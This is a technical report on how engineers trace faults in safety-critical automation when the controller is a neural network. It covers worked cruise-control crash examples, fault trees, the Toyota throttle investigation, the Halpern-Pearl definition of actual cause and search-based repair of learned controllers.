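# Tracing faults in safety-critical automation run by neural networks, and what interpretability would have to provide

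## How is a fault traced in ordinary automation, and what is a learned controller?

Automation lets a machine run without a person making each adjustment. A cruise control holds a car's speed, an autopilot holds an aircraft's heading, and a chemical plant keeps its tanks at the right level by constantly making small valve adjustments. Each has a controller, the part that uses measurements to determine what the machine does next. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, as formulas or program rules. They can also train a controller by having a computer adjust a mathematical function, usually a neural network, until it runs the machine well. The result is a learned controller, which much of the literature calls a policy.

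When an automated car or plant goes wrong, engineers have to find out which component failed, and then what inside it must change. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, argue that engineers cannot see which building block led to a failure when the blocks include black boxes such as neural networks. A black box is a component whose inputs and outputs anyone can record, but whose inner workings give people no usable explanation of why it acted. To judge that claim, we need to know how engineers trace faults when every part of the controller is readable.

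### The closed loop

Information runs from sensors to the controller, and commands run from the controller to the actuators, which are the brakes, motors and valves that act on the physical world. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, describe this flow as common to all such systems. The sensors then measure the world as the actuators have left it, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call the arrangement a closed loop. Bosio and Mueller write it as two equations:

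x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

u(t) = policy(x(t))

Here x(t) is the machine's state at time step t, u(t) is the command, f represents the physics that determines how the state changes from one step to the next, and the policy is the controller.

The running example is a car with adaptive cruise control, in a version taken from *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software tool for checking neural networks. A radar measures the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. When the road is clear, the car travels at the speed the driver has set, here 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Behind a slower car, it switches to keeping a safe distance, which in metres is 10 plus 1.4 times its own speed in metres per second, or 52 metres at 30 m/s. The state x consists of six numbers: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The command u is an acceleration, negative for braking,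 and the controller issues a new one every tenth of a second. The function f includes physical effects such as the lag of about half a second before the car's actual acceleration catches up with the command.

The feedback loop complicates any investigation. If the car brakes a little late, the next measured gap is shorter, the next braking command is harsher, and by the moment of impact nearly every recorded signal looks alarming. Investigators need to find the earliest point at which a component's output was wrong for the input it had received.

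### Component, fault and failure

Suppose the car hits the one ahead. The fault could be in the radar, the program that estimates distance and closing speed from radar echoes, the controller, or the brakes.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for such cases. It defines a component as itself a system, with components of its own, and the subdivision stops where nobody can discern further structure or nobody cares to. A failure is an event in which the system stops delivering correct service, as when the car fails to keep clear of traffic. A fault is the cause, such as a wrong line in the controller's code. The error comes between the two. It is a part of the system's internal state that is wrong, and it may or may not show on the outside. A fault can lie dormant. For example, a wrong line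 in an emergency-braking rule does nothing for months if the car never needs to brake in an emergency.

Older engineering texts use "fault" and "failure" differently. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reserves "failure" for a basic breakdown and uses "fault" for any untimely or unwanted event. Under those definitions, a relay that closes at the wrong moment because of a bad signal from upstream has a fault but not a failure. In this report, a fault is a defect in a component, and a failure occurs when the system does not do what it must.

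### Tracing the crash in a hand-written controller

This example uses a deliberately simple controller that can either hold the car's current speed or brake as hard as the car can. The figures are illustrative and ignore the lag in the brakes. The car is travelling at 30 m/s when another car, moving at a steady 10 m/s, pulls into its lane 27.5 metres ahead. The closing speed is 20 m/s, and full braking reduces it by 8 m/s every second.

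The requirement behind the braking rule is that an emergency stop must always remain possible. Braking at rate B cancels a closing speed v over a distance of v²/(2B), so the gap d has to satisfy

2 × B × d ≥ v²

which *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses as the safety condition for its own cruise-control case. With our figures v² is 400 and the car needs 25 metres. The programmer has turned this into a simple rule: hold speed while 2 × B × d exceeds v², otherwise brake.

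The car still crashes. Investigators trace the logged signals around the control loop. The radar recorded gaps of 27.5, 25.5 and 23.5 metres at successive tenths of a second, and dashboard video confirms these readings. The distance estimate matches the radar. The brakes reached full force as soon as they received the command, but it came with 23.5 metres left, 1.5 metres too late, and the car struck the one ahead at a closing speed of about 4.9 m/s. Since the radar, the estimate and the brakes all worked correctly, the controller is the remaining possible source of the fault.

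Next comes the rule that fired. Because the controller is a program, an engineer can put the logged numbers into it and read off what happened:

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Rule as written: 16 × gap | Command | Corrected rule: 16 × (gap − 2) | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 27.5 | 440 | hold | 408 | hold |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 408 | hold | 376 | brake |
| 0.2 | 23.5 | 376 | brake | – | already braking |

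At 0.1 seconds the rule compared 408 with 400 and held the speed. The arithmetic was right, but holding the speed was a mistake, because the car would cover another 2 metres of the gap before its next chance to brake, a tenth of a second later. The rule checked only whether an emergency stop was possible now, when to meet the requirement it also had to be possible at the next decision.

The engineer therefore replaces the gap in the rule with the gap minus the distance lost in one control period, which is the form *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* gives for the choice to hold speed. When the engineer replays the same scene, the car brakes at 25.5 metres and stops closing with half a metre left. The replay shows only that this crash would not recur, while the derivation covers every gap and closing speed for which the assumptions about braking hold.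 The engineer must also rerun all the earlier tests, because a controller that brakes sooner may now brake where it should not.

If the written requirement had asked only for enough room at the moment of the check, the code would have met it, and the trace would have led to a fault in the requirement itself. Avižienis and colleagues note that a service can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

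Engineers do much of this reasoning before any accident, and one of their main tools is the fault tree. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top ("car hits the car ahead with cruise control on") and works down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, such as the brake command coming too late or the brakes not responding. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur together. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a plant that loses all its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. After a crash, investigators can use the tree as a list of branches to rule out. Vesely and colleagues note that a tree covers only one top event and only the faults that the analyst found credible. The analyst must also choose a level of detail, and the tree does not describe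 what happens below that level. The method spread largely after accidents. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes how the nuclear industry turned to probabilistic risk assessment after Three Mile Island in 1979, and how NASA's own use grew after the loss of the Challenger in 1986.

A fault tree traces a failure to a component, and requirement-to-code traceability continues the search inside it. Traceability is a record of links, in both directions, between each requirement and the design element that answers it, the code that implements it and the test that checks it. NASA's rule *SWE-052* requires these links for the agency's more critical classes of software, along with links to the hazards that each requirement concerns. An engineer can follow the record back from a failed test to the requirement it was checking, and from there to whatever needs correcting.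 The record also exposes orphans, pieces of code with no parent requirement, which the team must then justify or discuss. In the cruise-control case, the hazard is a collision, the requirement is that an emergency stop stays possible, and one line of code implements it. Keeping such a record is laborious, and a link can lead to a bad rule, as it does here, but the engineer still knows where to look.

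### Training instead of writing

A neural network is a large formula built from small ones of the same form. Each small formula, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and an offset, and passes the sum through a simple function. In the cruise-control network, that function is the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

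The network of Tran and colleagues has five layers of 20 neurons, which is tiny by present standards. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which still uses the same cruise-control problem as a benchmark for checking methods, lists its five inputs: the set speed, the required time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. The first layer therefore has 120 adjustable numbers, the next four have 420 each, and the single output adds 21, for a total of 1,821 weights and offsets. These replace the hand-written braking rule.

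A training program, rather than a person, sets these numbers. In imitation learning, engineers collect examples from an expert, which may be a good driver or an existing controller. Each example pairs a state with the command the expert gave. The program feeds the states to the network and measures how far the network's commands are from the expert's, typically as the sum of the squared differences. For every weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower that sum, then shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of steps, the network gives roughly the same commands as the expert, at least in situations like those in the examples.

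Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The designers write a reward, a score for each time step, perhaps a point for travelling near the set speed and a heavy penalty for getting too close. The network then drives, nearly always in a simulator at first, and the training program records the states, commands and rewards. In the policy-gradient methods that *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) describes, the program estimates from these runs how the total reward would change with each weight, and moves the weights uphill:

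θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

where θ is the full list of weights, J(θ) the expected total reward, ∇J(θ) its slope with respect to each weight and α the size of the step. Many of these methods vary the commands at random during training, so that commands with better results become more likely. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) names three algorithms as the state of the art, known as PPO, SAC and TD3, and adds that respecting hard limits remains a major challenge in process control. A penalty in the reward discourages a violation without ruling it out.

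The reward itself is a likely source of mistakes. Bosio and Mueller chose a reward by trial and error to make a simulated pendulum swing up and stay upright, but training still often produced controllers that kept it spinning indefinitely.

After training, engineers usually freeze the weights, so the network always gives the same output for the same input. Zhang and Li contrast this with online training, in which the weights keep changing while the machine is in use, so checking must continue during use too. Freezing the weights does not protect against an inaccurate simulator. Tran and colleagues trained their cruise-control network on a simplified model of the car without friction. Their tool could prove that, in this model, the car kept its safe distance when the lead car started at 29 to 30 m/s and then braked suddenly. They then added a small friction term, which at 30 m/s changes the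 car's acceleration by less than 0.05 m/s². Every case they tried was now unsafe, a result they called surprising, although "unsafe" means closer than the prescribed distance, which is much less serious than a collision. The missing friction does not correspond to any line of code in the network.

### Where learned controllers are in use

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, because conventional automation had not kept the liquid level steady while also saving heat. A reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa ran the valves for 35 days in early 2022, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after nearly a year of field testing. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement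 learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that the controller has now run for more than four years. The claim that it saves about 40 per cent of the steam also comes from the companies.

The engineers trained this controller in a simulator, and then for six months operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the acceptable ones by hand. Rule-based limits and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed in force when it took over. Even so, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes plant staff recalling calls from operators who asked whether they could switch it off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The algorithm's name, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, suggests a kernel method, which is a different family of learned functions from neural networks. It is still a learned controller, and its operators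 had to judge behaviour that nobody had written down.

Zhang and Li's review of the research up to 2018 cites an aviation research project, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which combined neural networks trained beforehand with networks that kept learning during flight.

Most people will meet the technology in cars. Tesla's driving software uses neural networks to turn camera images into driving commands, and in the cars it sells, a driver must still watch the road. In October 2026 the American version was still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but in Europe Tesla had renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Tesla also runs robotaxis, and had registered 476 of them in Texas by 22 September 2026, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*, a Chinese history of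 the software. That month it put a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals into service in Austin. Tesla promises driving without supervision in customers' own cars in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

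## Why is a fault harder to trace when the controller is a neural network?

The investigators of the cruise-control crash compared the logged signals to find the faulty component, then read the controller's code to find the bad rule. The first step can still work when the controller is a neural network. If the radar, the distance estimate and the brakes all pass their checks, the controller is the only component left that could be at fault. Bosio and Mueller call this step "not possible" when some of the components are neural networks, which is too strong if taken literally.

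Tracing a fault to a component works only if people can read the signals that pass between components and tell whether each output was right for its input. That is harder when the control loop has delays, when one component compensates for another, or when components are entangled. Searching inside a neural network controller is also hard because no weight represents a requirement, and the mistake may lie in the training data or the reward.

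### No weight stands for a requirement

If the small network of 1,821 weights and offsets had been in control during the same crash, the engineer could see the whole computation by feeding in the logged inputs and repeating every multiplication. For a given input, some of the 100 ReLU neurons output zero. Once the engineer knows which ones, they can reduce the whole network, for that input, to one weighted sum of the five inputs plus a constant.

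That sum is exact, but it holds only while the same neurons stay on. A slightly shorter gap may switch one of them off, and then a different sum applies. A hundred neurons allow up to 2^100 on-off patterns, although only a small fraction of them can occur with five inputs. The multipliers also have no meaning that an engineer could check. In the hand-written rule, the 16 was twice the braking rate, so the engineer could ask what the programmer had assumed and notice the missing distance. In the network, the weights that produce the same mistake also control how the car behaves on a clear road, so no separate part of the network contains the mistake.

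The record linking hazards to requirements to code therefore stops at the network as a whole. Changing one weight to make the car brake sooner in this scene will also change the network's commands in situations unrelated to the crash.

Engineers sometimes have no precise requirement to start from when tracing a fault. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that this is the underlying problem with learned components, since engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write down what a correct output is. They contrast this with a tax program whose three parts calculate income, calculate deductions and write the return. Each part's output is right or wrong for the input it received, so if the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income part. A wrong output from a learned component doesn't establish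 a fault in this way, because its developers expect some wrong answers and judge it by how often it is right.

The problem is milder for cruise control, because the stopping-distance formula can show that a command was wrong even when a network issued it. No comparable formula defines which patterns of pixels represent pedestrians. Kästner and colleagues also concede that ordinary programs rarely come with complete specifications, though a programmer can in principle supply one when a dispute arises.

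### The harmful command can come long before the crash

Suppose the road is wet and full braking reduces the closing speed by only 5 m/s every second. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car needs 400 / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. The controller holds the car's speed when the gap is 41 metres and starts braking a tenth of a second later, when the gap is 39 metres.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Distance needed (m) | Command |
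|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 41 | 20 | 40 | hold |
| 0.1 | 39 | 20 | 40 | full braking |
| 1.1 | 21.5 | 15 | 22.5 | full braking |
| 2.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | full braking |
| 3.1 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 | full braking |
| 3.5 | 0 | 3.2 | 1 | full braking |

The car hits the one ahead at about 3 m/s, 3.4 seconds after it starts braking. The log shows that the controller is correctly braking as hard as it can at impact, and that every command since 0.1 seconds was also correct. Only the first command in the table is wrong, and the car was still safe when the controller issued it.

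At this closing speed, no command can prevent the collision once the gap is under 40 metres. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable the losing set. Here it contains every combination of gap and closing speed where the gap is less than v²/10. The harmful command is the one that takes the car into that set. An investigator who knows the boundary can find that command at once, because the gap is one metre too short at 0.1 seconds and stays exactly one metre too short until the car crashes.

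With two numbers and a steady car ahead, a person can work out the boundary by hand. For more complicated machines, Kresse and colleagues note, computing the losing set exactly can be intractable. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no program can do it in every case. In their experiments, they used a program that checks a learned cruise controller and corrects the commands that lead to collisions. With the losing set supplied, the program took about 3 seconds on average and never had to look more than one command ahead. When it had only the definition of a collision and did not store the hopeless states it found, it took 163 seconds. With a larger range of starting positions, it would have had to search sequences of 11 or more commands, which was impractical with the full choice of accelerations.

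A hand-written controller has the same delay, but its programmer usually had some safety margin in mind, and an investigator can look for it in the code. With a network, the investigator has to work out the boundary independently and then compare the log with it.

### A controller can hide a failing part

A feedback controller compensates for a worn part as it would for any other disturbance. If the brakes deliver only four-fifths of the deceleration that the controller commands, this hardly matters in ordinary traffic. As the gap shrinks, the controller commands harder braking until the car slows enough, and the driver notices nothing. But in an emergency that calls for full braking, the car slows by 4 m/s every second instead of 5. A car that starts braking 45 metres from an obstacle then needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40, and crashes at about 6 m/s.

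Investigators can find this fault if they have measurements of the force at the wheels as well as the command. If they have only the gap and the command, they will see months of normal driving followed by a crash, and it will look as if the controller changed.

Conventional controllers also compensate, often through a term that adds up past errors, but that term is a named quantity that engineers can log and watch for drift. A network can contain a correction that nobody recorded. Kästner and colleagues point out that some models may learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs. Suppose the radar on the car that collected the training data read 2 metres short. The network learned to compensate, so it treats a reading of 39 metres as 41. Later a workshop fits an accurate radar, and the car now brakes 2 metres too late. The new radar passes every check, but the network's weights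 still correct for the old radar's error. A programmer who had noticed the same error would have written a line that adds 2 metres, which the next engineer could have deleted.

### Correcting one component can make the result worse

In that example the car became more dangerous when the workshop fixed a part. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, observed the same kind of effect in a working system. The system captions photographs. It is not a control system and its outputs don't come back to it as inputs, but it has three learned components in a row, like the chain from sensor to command in a car. The first recognises objects and activities and passes on a list of words with confidence scores. The second turns the words into 500 likely sentences without using the picture. The third compares the sentences with the picture and picks the best one.

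The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the photograph contained no blender. The first component had put "blender" on the list, but with a low score of 0.57. The second generated an implausible sentence with that word, and the third selected the sentence despite the low score. Each component contributed to the mistake, and any of them could have prevented it.

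To find out which component mattered most, the researchers paid people online to correct each component's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Other workers judged the final captions. Before any corrections, 57.8 per cent of the captions for 1,000 pictures were satisfactory. Correcting the word recogniser increased the number of satisfactory captions by 18 per cent, correcting the sentence writer by 3 per cent, and correcting the final choice by 27 per cent. All the corrections together increased the number by 50 per cent, so that 86.9 per cent of the pictures had satisfactory captions. The designers had expected the word recogniser to matter more than the final choice.

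Yet some individual captions got worse after a correction. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the recogniser wrongly listed a computer. When people removed "computer" and supplied the correct words, the new caption included a person who was not in the picture, because the sentence writer gave a person with glasses a higher probability than a teddy bear with glasses. Correcting one part of the tax program can also expose a mistake elsewhere, but that mistake was already there and the engineer can identify it as one, whereas the sentence writer's estimate was reasonable given what people usually photograph.

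Over the whole collection, though, the components did not interfere with one another very much, since the separate gains add up to nearly the joint gain. Entanglement matters more when someone has to explain a single failure, which is the usual task after a crash. It can arise without joint training, since the developers had trained the three components separately. Nushi and colleagues built their method for systems in which information flows one way, so engineers would have to change it before using it on a control loop. Engineers can substitute one component's output and replay the scene, but a corrected command changes what the sensors would have measured next.

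### The defect may not be on board

A car leaves the factory with a trained controller but without the data, reward function or simulator used to train it. If the mistake is in one of these, investigators cannot find it by examining the car, even with access to every weight in the network.

The spinning pendulum in Bosio and Mueller's experiments is a good example because they published the reward. Each time step is worth 1 point, or 2 points if the pendulum is within about 29 degrees of upright, minus up to 1 point for the angle and a small amount for the force used. Balancing upright scores nearly 2 points per step, and hanging straight down scores nothing. Spinning at a steady speed scores about 0.6, because the average deduction for angle is half a point and the pendulum spends about 16 per cent of its time in the bonus zone. The search probably produced spinning so often because it scores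 far more than hanging, and there is little to gain from abandoning it until the search finds a program that balances. The controllers in this experiment were short programs, so the problem affects any controller that a computer has selected by its score. But an engineer can read a short program and see that nothing in it catches the pendulum at the top.

In imitation learning, the defect may be a situation missing from the training data. If none of the recorded drivers ever met a car cutting in at close range, the network's response there depends on how it happens to extend what it learned from longer distances. There is no wrong example to find, so investigators need the training data and have to think of checking what is missing from it. The friction missing from Tran and colleagues' simulator is the same kind of fault.

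### One network from sensor to steering

All the component checks so far depended on signals between components, but engineers can also build a system without those signals. Kästner and colleagues describe a version of Apollo, the self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, that combined 18 learned models. As an alternative, they describe a single end-to-end network that predicts the steering angle directly from the raw sensor data.

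When a single network turns camera images into braking commands, the log of a crash contains only the images, the command and the response of the brakes. Investigators can still check the camera and the brakes, but the log has no distance estimate for them to check. The network may have missed the other car, misjudged its distance, or registered both correctly and braked too late. In a modular system, these would be faults in different components, which different teams might have to correct. Here they are all faults in the network, so engineers can easily identify the faulty component but learn very little from doing so.

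Developers can add an output that reports the distance to the car ahead. This helps, but the part of the network that produces the brake command may not use the same information, so a correct report does not prove that the network based the command on that distance.

There are still good reasons to build such networks. An interface discards information, as when the captioning system's sentence writer had to work from a list of words without seeing the picture. People have to divide a large problem because they cannot keep all of it in mind, but Kästner and colleagues note that a learning algorithm does not have to. However, removing the interfaces to improve driving also removes the places where investigators used to locate faults. Nushi and colleagues' method has the same limit, since people can correct an intermediate output only if they can read it.

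### Large hand-written software can defeat investigators too

A fair comparison for a neural network is real control software, which can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, rather than a two-line braking rule. Engineers may fail to trace a fault in such software even though they can read every line. Toyota's electronic throttle is the best-known case.

Toyota recalled 8 million cars and trucks in 2009 and 2010 after reports of sudden acceleration. From the 2002 model year, the Camry had used an electronic system instead of a mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, which controls the engine's power. The US road-safety regulator asked NASA whether the electronics could be responsible. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) reports that engineers with unrestricted access to the design examined more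 than 280,000 lines of code with several automated tools and found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. They also had no car that reproduced the behaviour in tests.

NASA traced one physical defect in detail. In a faulty pedal from a customer's car, a microscopic whisker of tin had grown between two contacts and caused a partial short circuit. The short could open the throttle wide only if a second, very specific electrical fault was also present, and NASA found no sign of such pairs in the warranty records. The report adds that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

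U.S. Department of Transportation officials said they had found no electronic cause of dangerous unintended acceleration. A scientific panel later supported the finding but doubted that the regulators could investigate similar cases on their own without more technical expertise (Claims Journal, 2012).

A jury in Oklahoma heard a different account in 2013, in a lawsuit over a fatal Camry crash. The plaintiffs' software expert, Barr, presented *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, a set of slides reporting on about 18 months of work with the source code. The software ran 24 tasks at once. One of them, which the court called Task X, calculated the throttle command from the pedal position and also contained all five of the system's emergency modes. A single changed bit in memory could stop this task. The throttle motor would then keep following the last command, and pressing the accelerator would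 have no effect. When testers stopped the task in a real car with the cruise control on, the car accelerated for 30 seconds to more than 90 miles per hour, and no safeguard intervened.

Barr also disputed facts that NASA had relied on. Toyota had told NASA that one critical area of memory was at most 41 per cent full, but Barr's team calculated 94 per cent. The code had more than 11,000 global variables, which are values that many parts of a program can read or change. Another expert, Koopman, told the jury that five or ten would be fine but 10,000 would not (testimony quoted in Safety Research & Strategies, 2013).

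The jury blamed the software and awarded $1.5 million for each victim. In a post reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr wrote that his team had found the defects that NASA could not. But finding a defect that can cause an acceleration does not show that it caused this one. In his slides, Barr concedes that nobody can identify the specific defect with complete certainty, and calls the death of Task X more likely than not. The task's death alone also may not explain the acceleration. If the driver had already released the accelerator when the task stopped, the last throttle command should have been close to idle. If the throttle was open, pressing the brake afterwards should normally have triggered a check on a second processor. A wide-open throttle with the driver already braking therefore seems to require a second corrupted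 value, and in the slides Barr names no bug that produced one that day.

So readable code is not enough for fault tracing, and the claim that black boxes make it impossible needs a fairer comparison with conventional software. Much of the difficulty in the Camry case came from missing evidence. The 2005 Camry's event recorder kept no data from before an event, NASA found no way to recover the earlier state of the software, and restarting the engine removed the symptoms. A frozen network can be easier to investigate in this respect, because engineers can reproduce every output exactly if the car has logged every input. However, the network also runs on a computer with memory and competing tasks, so it can fail in the ways Barr described as well as in its own.

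The source code still gave both sides something definite to argue about. Barr could name an unprotected variable and a task whose failure went unnoticed, testers could stop that task in a car, and Toyota's experts could try to show that a safeguard would have acted. Barr also proposed that the second processor restart the main computer if the driver is braking and the throttle is not closing. Engineers can assess that rule without settling which bug caused the crash. They could give a learned controller a similar safeguard, but they would have to put it outside the network.

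## Can the responsible component be found without opening the network?

In the Camry case, testers stopped one software task in a real car and watched what the car did next. Investigators can run a similar experiment on a machine with a neural network, because they need access only to the signals going in and out. They replay the failure, usually in a simulator, replacing one component's behaviour and leaving everything else unchanged. Researchers did the same thing without a feedback loop when they had people correct the components of a photo-captioning system. If the failure disappears, what this shows about the replaced component depends on the replacement and on how the investigators interpret the result.

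### The but-for test

Investigators usually interpret a replay with the but-for test, which courts also use. Under this test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. The test gives the right answer for the crash with the hand-written braking rule: the rule was the cause, since the car stopped in time once the engineer corrected it.

It fails when either of two faults alone would cause the crash. Suppose the car is again closing at 20 m/s on a dry road and needs 25 metres to brake. A system without faults starts braking at a gap of 27 metres. This time the distance estimate is 4 metres too long, and the neural network controller does not brake until the estimate falls to 23 metres.

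| Distance estimate | Controller | Gap when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | faulty | 19 m | crash at 9.8 m/s |
| corrected | faulty | 23 m | crash at 5.7 m/s |
| faulty | corrected | 23 m | crash at 5.7 m/s |
| corrected | corrected | 27 m | no crash, 2 m left |

Correcting only the distance estimate or only the controller does not prevent the crash, so by the but-for test, neither fault caused it.

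The answer also depends on how the engineer describes the outcome. Either correction alone lowers the impact speed from 9.8 to 5.7 m/s, so each fault is a but-for cause of "a crash at more than 7 m/s". Investigators therefore have to decide what counts as the same failure before they run replays.

The test also fails when one fault causes the failure before another can. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, but without her throw, Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. In a car, the distance program might lose the other vehicle, so the controller never brakes. If the controller would have braked too late anyway, correcting the distance program does not prevent the crash.

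### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 that handles both cases. An actual cause is the cause of one particular event, such as this crash, as opposed to a general pattern such as "late braking causes crashes". Halpern and Pearl updated the definition in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015.

The definition starts from a causal model M, a list of variables with equations that show how they depend on one another. For the crash with two faults, let D be 1 if the distance estimate is faulty, C be 1 if the controller is faulty, and K be 1 if the car crashes. The equation for the crash is

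K = 1 if D = 1 or C = 1; otherwise K = 0

The letter u stands for circumstances outside the model, such as the traffic. The notation [D ← 0] means setting D to 0 and letting the equations determine the rest, which is what an engineer does by correcting a component and replaying the scene. The sign ⊨ means that a statement is true in the model, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In Halpern's 2015 version, the facts X = x are an actual cause of the outcome φ under three conditions:

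1. The facts and the outcome both occurred: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
2. Giving X some other value x′ would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some variables W frozen at the values w that they actually had: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

If nothing is frozen and X is a single fact, this is the but-for test. In the crash with two faults, setting only D to 0 does not prevent the crash, even with C frozen at its actual value of 1. Setting only C to 0 does not prevent it either, even with D frozen at 1. Setting both to 0 does prevent it, so the actual cause is D = 1 and C = 1 together, and each fault is part of the cause.

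The original version is more permissive. It lets the investigator give the variables in W values w′ that they did not actually have, provided that the suspected cause would still produce the outcome:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′] φ

The second line must also hold when any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. If the controller is correct, the crash depends on the distance estimate alone, so D = 1 is a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is C = 1. The two versions differ on what counts as a cause, but both give an engineer reason to try corrections in combination as well as one at a time.

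Freezing variables solves the case of the lost vehicle. We add a variable for whether the controller braked too late for the distance it received. In the actual crash its value is "no", because the controller received no distance. If we freeze it at "no" and restore the distance, the crash doesn't happen in the model, so losing the vehicle is an actual cause and the controller's bad threshold is not. The threshold is still a defect and could cause the next crash, and an engineer who corrects only the actual causes of past crashes will leave defects like it in place.

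Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of how much each cause contributed. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other people have to switch before the outcome depends on any one vote, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the crash with two faults, someone has to correct one component before the outcome depends on the other, so each fault has a responsibility of 1/2. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility. However, the measure ignores the size of a fault. If the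 distance estimate were wrong by 10 metres instead of 4, each fault would still have a responsibility of 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining it as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they knew. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the shooter with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. For a car crash, this measure would apply to the people who approved the controller.

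### Searching for a better controller

An engineer can correct the distance estimate with distances from dashboard video, but there is usually no correct version of a learned controller to substitute. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer search for one.

One method treats the controller as a table that lists an output for every possible input. The table can be filled in without seeing the weights, but the full table would be infinite because the inputs are continuous. The program therefore divides the inputs and outputs into cells, and keeps halving them until every input cell leads to a single output cell and the simplified table still makes the machine fail. The halving is sure to end if the network's output cannot jump when its input changes slightly, and if tiny changes to the controller do not affect whether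 the machine fails.

The program then turns each entry into a series of yes-or-no facts, such as "in this cell, the output is at least 0.3". The further an output moves from its original value, the more of these facts change. This lets the program apply Halpern and Pearl's third condition to the size of a change as well as to the number of entries.

To find a cause, the program repeatedly fills in the whole table at random and runs the simulator until the machine succeeds. It then moves the outputs back towards their original values in small steps, keeping each step if the machine still succeeds. The program reports the original outputs in the cells that still differ as the cause, and the new table is the repair.

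Lu and colleagues tested this on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. It cannot drive straight up the hill on the right, so it must first climb part of the hill on the left to gain momentum. The controller was a small neural network that received the car's position and speed and set the strength and direction of the push. With this controller, the car failed to reach the target in the required time of fewer than 110 steps.

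The program divided the position into 18 intervals and the speed into 14, which gave 252 input cells, and divided the push into 20 intervals. It found three random tables that worked and moved each one back towards the original, and all three resulting controllers got the car to the target in time. In the one the paper describes in detail, 153 of the 252 entries still differed from the original. Moving back in single steps took 9,149 seconds, and a faster search took 4,965 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the simulator.

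This cause is larger than the definition allows. A run of fewer than 110 steps uses fewer than 110 entries of the table, so more than 43 of the 153 changed entries had no effect on the repaired run, and the program could have restored them. It probably didn't because the published procedure goes through the table only once. An entry may affect the run when the program tests it, but no longer affect it after a later change sends the car along a different path.

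If the search finds a cause, the new table is guaranteed to repair the failure, but only for the starting state that the investigators examined. If the search tries 3,838 random tables and all of them fail, the investigators can be 95 per cent confident that at most one table in a thousand would succeed. Lu and colleagues take this to suggest that the cause is not the controller's behaviour alone, but perhaps another component, the environment or a combination.

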